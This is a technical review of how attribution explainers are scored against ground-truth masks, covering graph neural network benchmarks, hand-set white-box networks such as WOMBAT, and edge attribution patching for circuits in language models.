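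Researchers still assume that networks use the marked edges in BA-2motifs. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this dataset to study networks that produce their own explanations. They expect the ground-truth edges to be among those the network treats as important, because earlier experiments found that such networks usually give these edges high scores. But a high score is weak evidence that the network uses an edge. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that many networks of this type can predict optimally while their explanations are unrelated to how they infer the labels.

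**Trivial explanations.** On some benchmarks, an explainer can find the motif without any information about the model, for instance by picking the explained node's nearest neighbours. Suppose the explained node is a shoulder of a house in BA-Shapes, and the explainer scores each edge only by how close it is to that node. Three of the six house edges touch the node, and the other three are one step away. If the house joins the base graph at the bottom corner below this shoulder, the connecting edge is also one step away, and all other edges are further out. With ten of these further edges, the AUC is 0.98. If the house joins at the shoulder itself, the connecting edge touches the node. With ten other base-graph edges one step away and 100 further out, the AUC is then 0.97.

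In the experiments of Himmelhuber and colleagues, GNNExplainer's AUC for shoulder nodes was also 0.98. This shows that 0.98 is no achievement on this task, though GNNExplainer may do more than measure distance. *GraphFramEx* (2022) reports a similar result with real baselines. According to Chaszczewicz, simple scores such as PageRank, which rates nodes by their position in the graph, almost always beat the purpose-built explainers on the early synthetic datasets.

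A network that predicts badly may never have learned the intended rule. On Mutagenicity, a standard network in the experiments of Müller and colleagues classified only 81% of test molecules correctly, so for many of the rest, the mask is a poor guide to what the network used. Even an accurate network may use parts of the graph outside the mask because of its architecture. For example, a GCN scales each message according to the number of edges at the sending and receiving nodes. An edge that connects a house to the base graph therefore changes the messages inside the house, and a faithful explainer should assign that edge some importance.

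Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks to avoid these problems. In the infection benchmark, some nodes of a directed graph are infected, and the network must predict the length of the shortest path from an infected node to the node being explained. If there is only one such path, the label depends on every edge in it. In the negative-evidence benchmark, a graph has ten red, ten blue and 1,980 white nodes, and the network must decide whether a white node has more red or more blue neighbours. Red neighbours are evidence for the answer "red" and blue neighbours are evidence against it, so an explainer has to handle both. The third benchmark is about communities, which are groups of closely connected nodes.

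No explainer did well on all three. Chaszczewicz reports that the gradient methods had mixed results and that the two explainers designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, performed poorly. GNNExplainer's poor performance was hard to predict from its high AUCs on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles.

### Perfect networks with different rules

The most direct evidence against inferring from a model's accuracy that it uses the marked elements comes from *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024). They trained three types of network on four synthetic datasets. GIN and GC are ordinary graph networks with trained layers. GESN applies the same untrained layer repeatedly and trains only the final classifier. All three classified every training, validation and test graph correctly.

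Fontanesi and colleagues then computed a per-instance AUC over nodes, with the planted motif as the mask. GESN had clearly lower AUCs than the other two on three of the datasets. The reason was that a second rule, based on average degree (the average number of edges at each node), also gives perfect accuracy. In BA-2motifs, a graph with a ring has 25 nodes and 25 edges, so its average degree is 2. A house has one more edge than a ring, which raises the average to 2.08. A network can therefore separate the classes without recognising either shape.

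They made a second mask for this rule, which marks the nodes with more than three edges, and scored the same explanations again. The results for BA-2motifs were:

| Network | Explainer | AUC, motif as mask | AUC, high-degree nodes as mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GESN | Class activation mapping | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
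| GIN | Class activation mapping | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GC | Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GC | Class activation mapping | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Scored against the usual mask, integrated gradients is a mediocre explainer for GESN and a perfect one for GIN. Against the second mask, it is perfect for GESN and worse than chance for GIN. Most likely, it describes both networks well and the networks use different rules.

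That reading assumes that the explainers are faithful, which is what a benchmark is supposed to test. The assumption is safest for GESN, where two different explainers both reach 1.00 with the high-degree mask. It is less safe elsewhere. For GIN on a dataset that plants grids instead of houses, integrated gradients matches the high-degree mask better (1.00 against 0.86), while class activation mapping matches the motif better (0.95 against 0.82). Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients favour high-degree nodes when the node features carry no information. If so, some of the agreement with the high-degree mask comes from the explainer rather than the network.

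An experiment in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2023) shows the opposite error, a high AUC for a network that doesn't rely on the motif. The MixMotif dataset lets the researchers control how strongly each motif is associated with a particular type of base graph, so they can train a network that is biased towards the base graph. A faithful explanation should expose this bias, but PGExplainer still highlighted the motifs and gave much the same explanations as for an unbiased network. A user relying on its AUC would therefore have missed the bias.

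### Suppressor variables

In the examples so far, the model does not use something that the mask marks. A model can also correctly use something that the mask leaves out. One example is a suppressor, a feature that has no association with the label but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

A linear model with two features is enough to show this. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be random noise that is independent of y. One sensor records the signal and the noise together, and another records only the noise:

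x₁ = y + d, x₂ = d.

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers y without error. Because x₂ alone carries no information about y, a mask of the features associated with the label marks x₁ but not x₂. Yet the model needs both. If d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the best prediction from x₁ alone is right only 69% of the time.

Suppose y = 1 and d = −3, so that x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −3. The model correctly outputs −2 + 3 = 1. Measured from a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes −2 and x₂ contributes +3. An explainer that reports these contributions exactly ranks the noise sensor, x₂, first and gets an AUC of 0. Over many cases its average AUC is 0.60, with or without absolute values. That is only slightly better than guessing, which would average 0.5, even though the model and the explanation are both perfect.

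Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues, who have studied suppressors in linear models and brain imaging, fault the explainers instead. People who see a highlighted feature usually conclude that it is related to the label, and for a suppressor that conclusion is false. A doctor might look for disease in a brain region whose signal the model uses only to subtract noise. On this view, highlighting x₂ should count as an error, as it does under the mask. But then the AUC measures whether an explanation identifies features related to the label, and an explainer can score poorly because it describes the model correctly.

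### Equally accurate models and fixed masks

The three perfect networks of Fontanesi and colleagues form a Rashomon set, which is a set of models that predict about equally well. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that explanations are most useful for telling such models apart, for example by showing which of them relies on a protected attribute such as race. If the ground truth is fixed for each input, however, the best-scoring explanation is the same for every model in the set, so the evaluation rewards explainers that hide the differences between models.

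The worked example compares two linear models, one with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3, which are assumed to make similar predictions. Six common measures of agreement with the ground truth give any explanation the same score for both models, although the relative importance of the features differs. This example is weaker than the general argument because its ground truth is each model's own coefficients, so it isn't fixed, and the measures miss the difference only because they compare ranks and signs. AUC has the same limitation. The general argument applies fully to masks that come from the data, as they do in nearly all the graph benchmarks.

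Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE that needs no mask. For each input, it takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and uses only those features to predict the model's output from the most similar inputs in the dataset. The score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly. In their tests, AXE detected every attempt at "fairwashing", in which someone alters a discriminatory model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explainers overlook the protected attribute.

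AXE measures which features predict the model's output, and these can differ from the features the model uses. If one feature is an exact copy of another and the model uses only the first, AXE gives an explanation that names the second the same score as one that names the first. In the sensor example with n = 1, AXE ranks x₁ above x₂ because x₁ predicts the output up to 69% of the time, while x₂ does no better than a coin toss. It therefore agrees with the mask even when x₂ contributed more. Rawal and colleagues designed AXE for tables of features, and adapting it to graphs would require a way to compare edges between graphs of different shapes.

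### Benchmarks that leave the model no choice

Defenders of ground-truth masks can accept all these examples and blame the benchmarks rather than the method. If only one rule gives the right labels, an accurate model has to use it. Proszewska and colleagues rely on this idea when they label real molecules by explicit rules.

The fourth dataset of Fontanesi and colleagues supports the defence. In HouseColors, the class depends on whether a graph contains a green house or a blue one, and the average degrees of the two classes overlap completely, so networks can't use average degree as a shortcut. With integrated gradients and class activation mapping, all three networks had AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00 against the motif. Removing one shortcut was enough to make the mask and the networks agree again. However, benchmark designers can remove only the shortcuts they think of, and the one in BA-2motifs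 went unnoticed even though many researchers had used the dataset.

Agarwal and colleagues designed the ShapeGGen generator to produce graphs without redundant or trivial explanations. Like McCloskey and colleagues, they keep the best score when several masks are valid. On BA-Shapes, this rule could accept the house, the triangle or the square. An explanation that marks the triangle would then no longer lose points, but it would also get a full score even if the network uses the square.

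Evaluators can also test a mask before using it. *GInX-Eval* (2023) proposes validating ground-truth masks by removing edges and retraining the network. If accuracy stays high without the marked edges, the labels can't depend on them alone. This filter is useful, but it would miss both main problems described here. Deleting a whole house removes the evidence even if the triangle alone would have been enough. In BA-2motifs, removing the motif's edges leaves 20 edges in every graph, whether it had a house or a ring. The average-degree rule therefore stops working too, and the mask passes although GESN doesn't rank the motif first. Setting the network's rule by hand is a more certain solution because nobody has to infer the rule.

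### True to the model or true to the data

Scoring against ground truth can also be defended without claiming that it measures faithfulness. Many people who explain a model care more about the world than about the model. A chemist who trains a network on toxicity data wants to know which group of atoms makes a molecule toxic, and an explanation that highlights a shortcut in the dataset is useless for that, even if it is faithful to the model.

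Researchers who study Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among features, distinguish attributions that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". Suppose two features always have the same value and the model uses only the first. An attribution that is true to the model gives the first feature all the credit. One that is true to the data divides the credit equally, since both features carry the same information about the label. If the mask marks both features and all unmarked features score zero, the first attribution has an AUC of 0.75 and the second has an AUC of 1.0.

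AUC against a well-made mask is a sensible measure for the chemist, but it depends on both the network and the explainer. GESN with class activation mapping is a poor tool for finding motifs in BA-2motifs, and its AUC of 0.77 correctly reflects that. The score does not show that class activation mapping is a poor explainer, because replacing GESN with GIN raises the AUC to 0.91 with the explainer unchanged. An auditor who wants to know whether a network uses a shortcut instead needs an explainer that marks the shortcut, even though this lowers the AUC.

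An attribution can also be true to the data without identifying the cause. In the wolf and husky photographs, for instance, such an attribution assigns credit to the snow, which a mask drawn around the animal excludes. The mask encodes knowledge from outside the dataset that a model trained only on those 20 photographs could not have learned.

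## Graph networks whose decision rule is set by hand

The designer of a hand-set graph network picks a decision rule, chooses weights that implement it, and derives the ground-truth mask from it. If an explainer's ranking disagrees with the mask, the disagreement cannot come from a shortcut learned in training, because the network was not trained.

Researchers call a model with a known rule a white box. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists linear regressions, decision trees and small neural networks with manually set parameters among the white boxes used to test explainers.

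Monti et al. (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, applied the idea to models that classify the nodes of a graph. They start from the premise that an explainer should detect whether a model relies on a particular feature to classify a node. They built three types of white-box classifier and proved that the features that can change a node's classification match a ground-truth set fixed in advance. They then tested explainers on synthetic and real graphs and found that easily overlooked technical details often affected the explainers in counter-intuitive ways.

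### A majority vote with known edges

*A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) extends the approach from features to edges. Its network imitates label propagation, in which unlabelled nodes repeatedly adopt the majority label of their neighbours. With two classes, a node starts as (1, 0) if it belongs to the first class, (0, 1) if it belongs to the second, and (0, 0) if its class is unknown. Each layer adds up the neighbours' vectors, subtracts each class's total from the other's, and replaces negative results with zero. A node with three neighbours in the first class and one in the second gets the sum (3, 1), then (2, −2), and finally (2, 0), so it joins the first class. Before the next layer, the network rescales every non-zero vector to length 1 so that each labelled neighbour counts equally.

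Nerini and colleagues decide which edges are important by finding sets of edges whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or less. A set counts only if no smaller part of it would be enough. An edge is positive if it belongs to at least one such set. In the example, removing any two of the three edges from first-class neighbours produces a tie, but removing just one does not, so all three edges are positive. The edge from the second-class neighbour is negative because removing it strengthens the prediction.

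For two layers, they prove that edges from neighbours that hold the predicted class after the first layer are important, as are edges that bring this class to those neighbours. The definition also covers edges that the proof does not list. Suppose the target has one neighbour that votes for the predicted class and another that casts no vote because its own neighbours are split one to one. Removing the edge that brings the predicted class to the split neighbour makes that neighbour vote for the other class, which ties the final vote. That edge is important by the definition, but a mask built only from the proof would label it 0.

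The experiments covered random graphs and three networks of scientific papers linked by citations. Two of the explainers, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass the output backwards through the layers and divide it among the inputs. On the citation networks, the mean PR AUC over 100 explained nodes was:

| Graph | Scores | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | Deconvolution | LRP |
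|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | original | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.913 | 0.994 |
| Cora | corrected | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| PubMed | original | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.989 |
| PubMed | corrected | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| OGBN-ArXiv | original | 0.953 | 0.921 | 0.657 | 0.975 |
| OGBN-ArXiv | corrected | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.992 |

Explainers often highlighted an edge into a neighbour whose own edge to the target was unimportant. The correction addresses this by lowering the scores of all edges into B if the explainer considers the edge from B to A unimportant. Part of the gain arises because the correction and the mask make the same assumption about how messages travel. The correction would also penalize the important edge into the split neighbour, because that neighbour's own edge to the target carries no vote.

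Nerini and colleagues compute ROC AUC and PR AUC separately for each explained node, over the edges in its two-step neighbourhood. They prefer PR AUC because irrelevant edges "vastly outnumber" relevant ones. The size of this imbalance depends on which edges the neighbourhood includes. In their densest random graph, with 1,000 nodes and about 50 neighbours each, roughly 2,550 edges can carry a message to the explained node in two layers. By the majority rule, about a fifth or more of these should be important. If the neighbourhood includes every edge between nodes within two steps, it has about 42,000 edges, most of which cannot affect the explained node.

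Explanations also got worse as the random graphs became denser, partly for numerical reasons. Multiplying the network's weights by a positive factor does not change the predicted class, but shrinking them raised deconvolution's PR AUC on the dense graph to about the level of integrated gradients. The cause is probably the network's final step, a sigmoid that turns the vote into a probability. For a margin of 20 votes, single-precision arithmetic rounds the sigmoid to 1. Its computed slope is then zero, and all scores based on that slope tie. With weights a quarter as large, the margin shrinks to 5 and the slope is about 0.007, which is enough to rank the edges.

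### Fourteen networks for fourteen motifs

In October 2026, Matuszek and colleagues extended hand-set networks to real molecules with WOMBAT, a set of 14 graph networks that each detect one motif. They chose the motifs from a published list of 4,860 substructures common in biologically active compounds. They considered only the 1,655 substructures without rings, because standard message passing cannot in general recognise particular rings, and picked 14 of different sizes.

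The input for an atom records its element and the number of hydrogens attached to it, and the input for a bond records its type. The message from atom i to atom j is a product of three factors,

message = ReLU(xᵢ · W_from) × ReLU(xⱼ · W_to) × ReLU(eᵢⱼ · W_bond),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the sender, the receiver or the bond is of the wrong kind, its factor is zero and so is the message. The product therefore works as a logical "and". To count neighbours, the network adds up the messages and subtracts a constant: a feature that requires at least three matching neighbours subtracts 2, so it stays at zero until the third one.

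The network for Pattern 12 needs only one layer with two features. The motif is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a bond to some other non-hydrogen atom. One feature is positive for a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and the other is positive for a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to any atom. If both are positive for the same carbon, the molecule contains the motif. The largest network, for Pattern 3, has seven layers.

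Each network comes in two versions that differ only in the readout, the step that turns the atoms' final features into one output. For each atom, both versions first multiply its final features to get a product p, which is positive only if all of them are. The two readouts are

r₁ = the largest p of any atom

r₂ = 1 − the product, over all atoms, of ReLU(1 − p).

The first can grow without limit, while the second never exceeds 1.

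Matuszek and colleagues tested the networks on molecules from the public database PubChem. For each motif they drew three sets of up to five million molecules each: molecules that contain the motif, random molecules that do not, and molecules that lack it but share at least half of its structural fingerprint. Neither version of any network made an error. This is strong evidence against false positives, since each network was tested on more than five million molecules without its motif. The evidence against false negatives is weaker for the rare motifs, because only 24 molecules contained Pattern 3 and only 34 contained Pattern 5.

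The networks use slightly looser motif definitions than the published list, because message passing cannot always check that two required neighbours are different atoms. For Pattern 2, the two definitions disagree on 184 of 248 molecules, either on whether the motif is present or on which atoms belong to it. The mask uses the looser definition, which the network implements, so the disagreement does not weaken the test of the explainers.

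### Scores of seven explainers

The mask marks the atoms of every occurrence of the motif in a molecule. Matuszek and colleagues scored up to 10,000 molecules with each motif, or up to 100 for the two slowest explainers, and averaged AUC and AP over molecules. The means over the 14 motifs were:

| Explainer | AUC, r₁ | AUC, r₂ | AP, r₁ | AP, r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
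| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Input × gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.343 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.404 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| Chance level | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer have near-chance mean AUCs because their explanations for 13 of the 14 motifs contained no ranking. On those motifs, both explainers had an AUC of exactly 0.500 with a standard error of 0.000, and an AP equal to the prevalence, as constant scores would give. On Pattern 12 with r₂, both reached an AUC of 1.000 after rounding. The mean of thirteen values of 0.5 and one of 1 is 0.536.

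PGExplainer fails partly because of its design. It scores an edge from the final features of the edge's two nodes, and in these networks most atoms, including many in the motifs, end with all features at zero. Every edge between two such atoms gets the same score, so training cannot make PGExplainer distinguish the motif edges among them from the irrelevant ones. Training was also unstable. For Pattern 14, a chlorine atom on a carbon with two hydrogens, the best settings from a grid search worked in only one of seven runs.

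GNNExplainer did no better on Pattern 14. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule, and none gave a correct explanation. GNNExplainer starts from weights well below 1, where the thresholds inside most of these networks probably hold the output at zero. Small changes to the weights would then leave the output unchanged, so GNNExplainer could not learn from them. Softening the network by replacing products with minimums did not help in more than 11,000 further attempts.

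Saliency's AUC drops with r₂ for a simpler reason. Saliency uses only the gradient at the actual input. With r₁, strengthening a motif atom's features raises the output. With r₂, the output is already at its maximum of 1 when the motif is present, and a small change leaves it there, so every gradient is zero and all atoms tie. Both versions classified every test molecule correctly, but saliency's mean AUC is 0.97 with r₁ and 0.50 with r₂.

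Integrated gradients does better with r₂ because r₁ takes a maximum, which passes the gradient to only one occurrence of the motif. If a molecule contains two separate occurrences of equal size and all atoms outside the one that receives the gradient tie at zero, the AUC is 0.75. The effect is largest for Pattern 10, a branching carbon atom with its three neighbours, which can easily occur several times in a molecule. For this pattern, integrated gradients has an AUC of 0.870 with r₁ and 1.000 with r₂.

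Shapley value sampling estimates an element's average contribution by adding the elements to an empty input in many random orders. Its mean AUC barely depends on the readout, but it makes small errors on large motifs. With r₂, it ranked all motif atoms first in only three of 22 molecules with Pattern 3, whereas integrated gradients did so in all 22. More samples improved its results.

### How an atom outside the motif gains attribution

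Integrated gradients still fails on some molecules with r₂. On Pattern 4, it ranked the atoms perfectly in 964 of 1,137 molecules and imperfectly in the other 15% or so. The mean AUC for this motif is still 0.992, so the imperfectly ranked molecules must average about 0.95. The usual error is therefore a few misplaced atoms in an otherwise good ranking.

Pattern 4 includes a nitrogen atom bonded to three carbons: two that begin ethyl groups (chains of two carbons) and one that begins a chain to the rest of the motif. In the molecule that Matuszek and colleagues traced, the nitrogen also has a fourth carbon, a methyl group outside the motif. The methyl carbon nevertheless gets a higher score than two of the motif's atoms. Since the weights are known, they could follow its influence through the network:

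1. Integrated gradients multiplies all inputs by a number α, raises α from 0 to 1, and adds up the gradients along the way.
2. At a given α, each of the four carbons sends the nitrogen a message of α × α × α. One feature detects nitrogen atoms with at least four carbons by subtracting 3 from the sum, so its value is ReLU(4α³ − 3). It is zero until α reaches about 0.91.
3. Beyond that point, a slightly stronger methyl carbon raises the value of this feature.
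4. Later layers pass the increase on, from the nitrogen to the chain and then to the readout. They have thresholds of their own, so the methyl carbon affects the output only from α ≈ 0.96, and most strongly near 0.98.
5. At α = 1 the output is at its maximum and the gradient is zero again, but the methyl carbon keeps the positive total it collected on the way.

Two of the 31 molecules tested for Pattern 5 show a similar effect. In one of them, a carbon in a ring outside the motif ranks above part of the motif. With every other atom at full strength, the output under r₂ is the same whether this carbon is present, absent or partly present. The carbon affects the output only when integrated gradients weakens all atoms together. The network is then close to its threshold, and the small activation the carbon adds helps it cross.

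### Whether such atoms belong in the mask

Matuszek and colleagues call both explanations unfaithful because the motif alone is necessary and sufficient for the network's answer. This argument is convincing for the ring carbon in Pattern 5 but less so for the methyl carbon in Pattern 4.

The Pattern 4 network has separate circuits for nitrogen atoms with three carbons and with four, because a fourth carbon would disrupt the count in the three-carbon circuit. When the methyl carbon is present, the four-carbon circuit produces the answer and switches off the three-carbon circuit. If an evaluator removes the methyl carbon completely, the three-carbon circuit produces the same answer. But at half strength, the methyl carbon activates the four-carbon feature enough to switch off the three-carbon circuit but not enough for the four-carbon circuit's signal to get through, so the output drops to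 0.

Whether the methyl carbon belongs in the mask depends on what it means for the network to "use" an atom. If the network uses an atom only when removing it changes the prediction, the methyl carbon doesn't belong and the integrated gradients attribution is wrong. If the mask should show what produced the output for this particular molecule, the methyl carbon arguably belongs, because the active circuit depends on its message. Even when the network's rule is known, the evaluator has to choose between these two definitions.

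### Perfect AUC and fidelity

Matuszek and colleagues prefer the first definition, and they show that their mask does as well as possible when tested by removal. They use two measures of fidelity. Let f be the output of a network with readout r₂, which is 1 for a graph that contains the motif and 0 for any other. For a graph G and a selected part S,

fidelity⁺ = f(G) − f(G without S)

fidelity⁻ = f(G) − f(S alone).

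A good selection has a high fidelity⁺, because removing it destroys the prediction, and a low fidelity⁻, because keeping it alone preserves the prediction. Their theorem states that if an explanation of a graph with the motif has an AUC of 1, some threshold on its scores selects a part with the best possible value of both. The proof takes three lines:

1. With an AUC of 1, every atom in the mask scores above every other atom, so a threshold between the two groups selects exactly the mask.
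2. The mask contains all occurrences of the motif, so removing it gives fidelity⁺ = 1 − 0 = 1, and keeping only the mask gives fidelity⁻ = 1 − 1 = 0.
3. Since f is always 0 or 1 and f(G) = 1, no selection can have a fidelity⁺ above 1 or a fidelity⁻ below 0.

The proof needs f to recognise the motif in molecules with atoms cut out, whereas the tests on PubChem used whole molecules.

The converse of the theorem is false, because every explanation has a threshold with perfect fidelity, however poor its ranking. An explanation that gives every atom the same score has an AUC of 0.5, and a threshold at that score selects the whole graph. Removing the whole graph leaves no motif, so fidelity⁺ is 1, and keeping it changes nothing, so fidelity⁻ is 0. A threshold at the lowest score gives the same result for any explanation, even one with an AUC of 0.

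To rule out the whole graph, an evaluator must also measure sparsity, the share of atoms that the selection leaves out. Matuszek and colleagues prove that if the motif occurs only once, the mask has the highest sparsity of any selection with a fidelity⁻ of 0. Any smaller selection would then lack at least one motif atom, so the network would output 0.

With more than one occurrence, the result no longer holds. Suppose a molecule of 30 atoms contains two separate occurrences of a five-atom motif. The following selections all have a fidelity⁻ of 0:

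| Selection | Atoms | Fidelity⁺ | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole molecule | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask (both occurrences) | 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One occurrence and one atom of the other | 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| One occurrence | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |

The six-atom selection scores better than the mask on sparsity and the same on both kinds of fidelity. Matuszek and colleagues consider such a selection unintuitive, and most chemists would probably agree, since it treats two identical groups differently. This judgment is about what people want from an explanation, which the fidelity measures do not capture.

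### Why WOMBAT is a poor leaderboard

Matuszek and colleagues "strongly caution" against using WOMBAT mainly to rank explainers. One reason is that many different weights carry out the same rule, and the choice of weights can decide which explainer looks good. They built three more networks for Pattern 12, checked each on a million molecules, and scored the explainers again with r₂:

| Network for Pattern 12 | Explainer | Mean AUC | Molecules ranked perfectly |
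|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one layer | Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 100% |
| Six layers, four of them only copying | Integrated gradients | 0.97 | 7.6% |
| Two layers, signal ends on the motif's carbon | PGExplainer | 1.000 | 100% |
| Three layers, signal ends on the carbon's neighbours | PGExplainer | 0.983 | 5% |

The copying layers preserve each feature by multiplying it by a signal that every bonded atom sends. This does not change the result for a real molecule, but it gives each neighbour a small gradient along the integrated gradients path. In the three-layer network, the signal that the motif is present ends up on atoms next to the motif's carbon, so PGExplainer cannot distinguish an edge inside the motif from one that leads away from it.

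PGExplainer's small errors on the original network have another cause. The network requires two features on the same carbon, but PGExplainer learned to check only the one for the double bond to oxygen. In most molecules, a carbon with this feature also has the other. The exceptions are formyl anions, whose carbon has no further neighbour, and PGExplainer wrongly highlights them.

Scores also change with the architecture. Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of GINEConv, a more conventional type of graph network, so that it detects molecules with both a fluorine atom and a C=O group. It classified all of about a million test molecules correctly, but no explainer's mean AUC was above 0.79:

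| Explainer | Mean AUC on GINEConv |
|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Input × gradient | 0.71 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 |
| SubgraphX | 0.66 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.65 |
| PGExplainer | 0.50 |

Much of the loss comes from atoms that the network uses only to receive a message. This network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, the same as for a missing atom, so methods that compare the input with an all-zero baseline give oxygen no credit. The atom next to the fluorine must be present to receive the fluorine's message, but its own features add nothing. The mask marks both the oxygen and this atom. An explainer that ranked the fluorine and the carbon of the C=O group first and tied the other two with the rest of the molecule would get an AUC of 0.75.

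An explainer's ranking on one white box predicts little about its ranking on another. GNNExplainer gave constant scores on 13 of the 14 WOMBAT motifs, tied with integrated gradients on GINEConv, and had a PR AUC of at least 0.95 on the citation networks of Nerini and colleagues.

### Whether trained networks fail in the same way

The hand-set networks show that certain failures can happen, but not how often they happen in trained networks. Proszewska and colleagues applied several of the same explainers to a trained GIN. GNNExplainer's AUC was low on GIN, as it was on WOMBAT. But integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling, which both reached at least 0.97 on WOMBAT, had mean AUCs for atoms of only 0.72 and 0.71 on GIN.

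This gap does not measure how much harder trained networks are to explain. Proszewska and colleagues' tasks include ring patterns, which WOMBAT leaves out, and GIN may get some answers right without using the marked atoms. Separating these causes from the explainer's errors would require knowing GIN's decision rule.

The WOMBAT networks are also unusual in ways that could hide or exaggerate a failure. Their messages are zero unless sender, receiver and bond all match, which keeps most atoms outside the motif from influencing anything. Matuszek and colleagues suspect integrated gradients would credit more irrelevant atoms in a network that lets more of these messages through. The six-layer network is consistent with this, but they designed that network to produce the effect.

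The difference may be reversed for PGExplainer. Its main problem in WOMBAT is that most atoms end with identical features, and nothing in particular would make a trained network set them all to exactly zero. Features can still become nearly identical after many layers, an effect known as oversmoothing. This is easy to check in a given trained network, because the final features are available before running PGExplainer.

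## Edge attribution inside language models

Researchers also use AUC to score attributions for edges, the connections between a language model's components. The ground-truth mask marks the edges that carry out a particular task. It can mark fewer than 1% of the edges, and for an ordinary trained model nobody can be sure it is correct.

### Edges, patching and circuits

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components take as input. A component's input is therefore the sum of the earlier outputs, so the network's graph has an edge from each component to every later one.

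*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives 32,923 for the same model. The difference of 432 is three per head, so the larger figure probably includes the links between each head and its own query, key and value inputs.

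Activation patching replaces the value an edge carries with the value it carries when the model reads a different, "corrupted" prompt. If the model's answer then changes a lot, the edge mattered. The receiver's input is a sum that includes the sender's output, so a researcher can patch one edge by subtracting the sender's normal output from that input and adding its corrupted output (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*).

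With many such experiments, researchers have found circuits by hand. A circuit is a subset of the components and edges said to carry out a task. Three of these circuits became the usual ground truth:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI).** The prompt mentions John and Mary, then says that Mary gave something to, and GPT-2 small should answer "John". The corrupted prompt uses unrelated names.
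- **Greater-than.** GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should choose a number above 17.
- **Docstring.** A small four-layer model predicts which variable name comes next in the documentation of a Python function.

The circuit's edges are the positives in the mask, but the published circuits mostly describe groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to decide which edges these groups imply. They connected every member of one group to every member of the next. For IOI, they also added all connections between the MLPs and the circuit's heads, although the original study had not examined MLPs. For greater-than, one set of edges into the middle layers would have made up more than half the circuit, so they kept only those from early MLPs. The researchers who found the docstring circuit had suggested its edges but lacked the software to test them.

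### How edge attribution patching scores an edge

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and record the value that each edge carries in both runs.
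2. Choose a measure L of how well the model does the task. For IOI, this is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to each edge's value on the clean prompt.
4. Estimate the effect of patching the edge as

 score = (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient.

5. Combine the scores from many pairs of prompts into one by taking absolute values and a mean.
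6. Sort the edges by this score and keep the top k.

Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.3, −0.2). The change is (−2, 0.5), so the score is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7. Patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.7. One backward pass is enough for the whole network because all edges into a component are added together and so share the same gradient.

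Taking the absolute value of the scores keeps edges that work against the right answer, as some heads in the IOI circuit do. Syed and colleagues do not make clear whether they average before or after taking absolute values, which can change the result. An edge that scores +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half gets 0 if they average first and 1 if they take absolute values first.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP's linear estimates correlated weakly with exact patching in the docstring model (R² = 0.27) and overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. EAP fails completely when the gradient is zero, which rules out a popular choice for L, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the patched and the original model. Without a patch, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and all edges tie at a score of zero.

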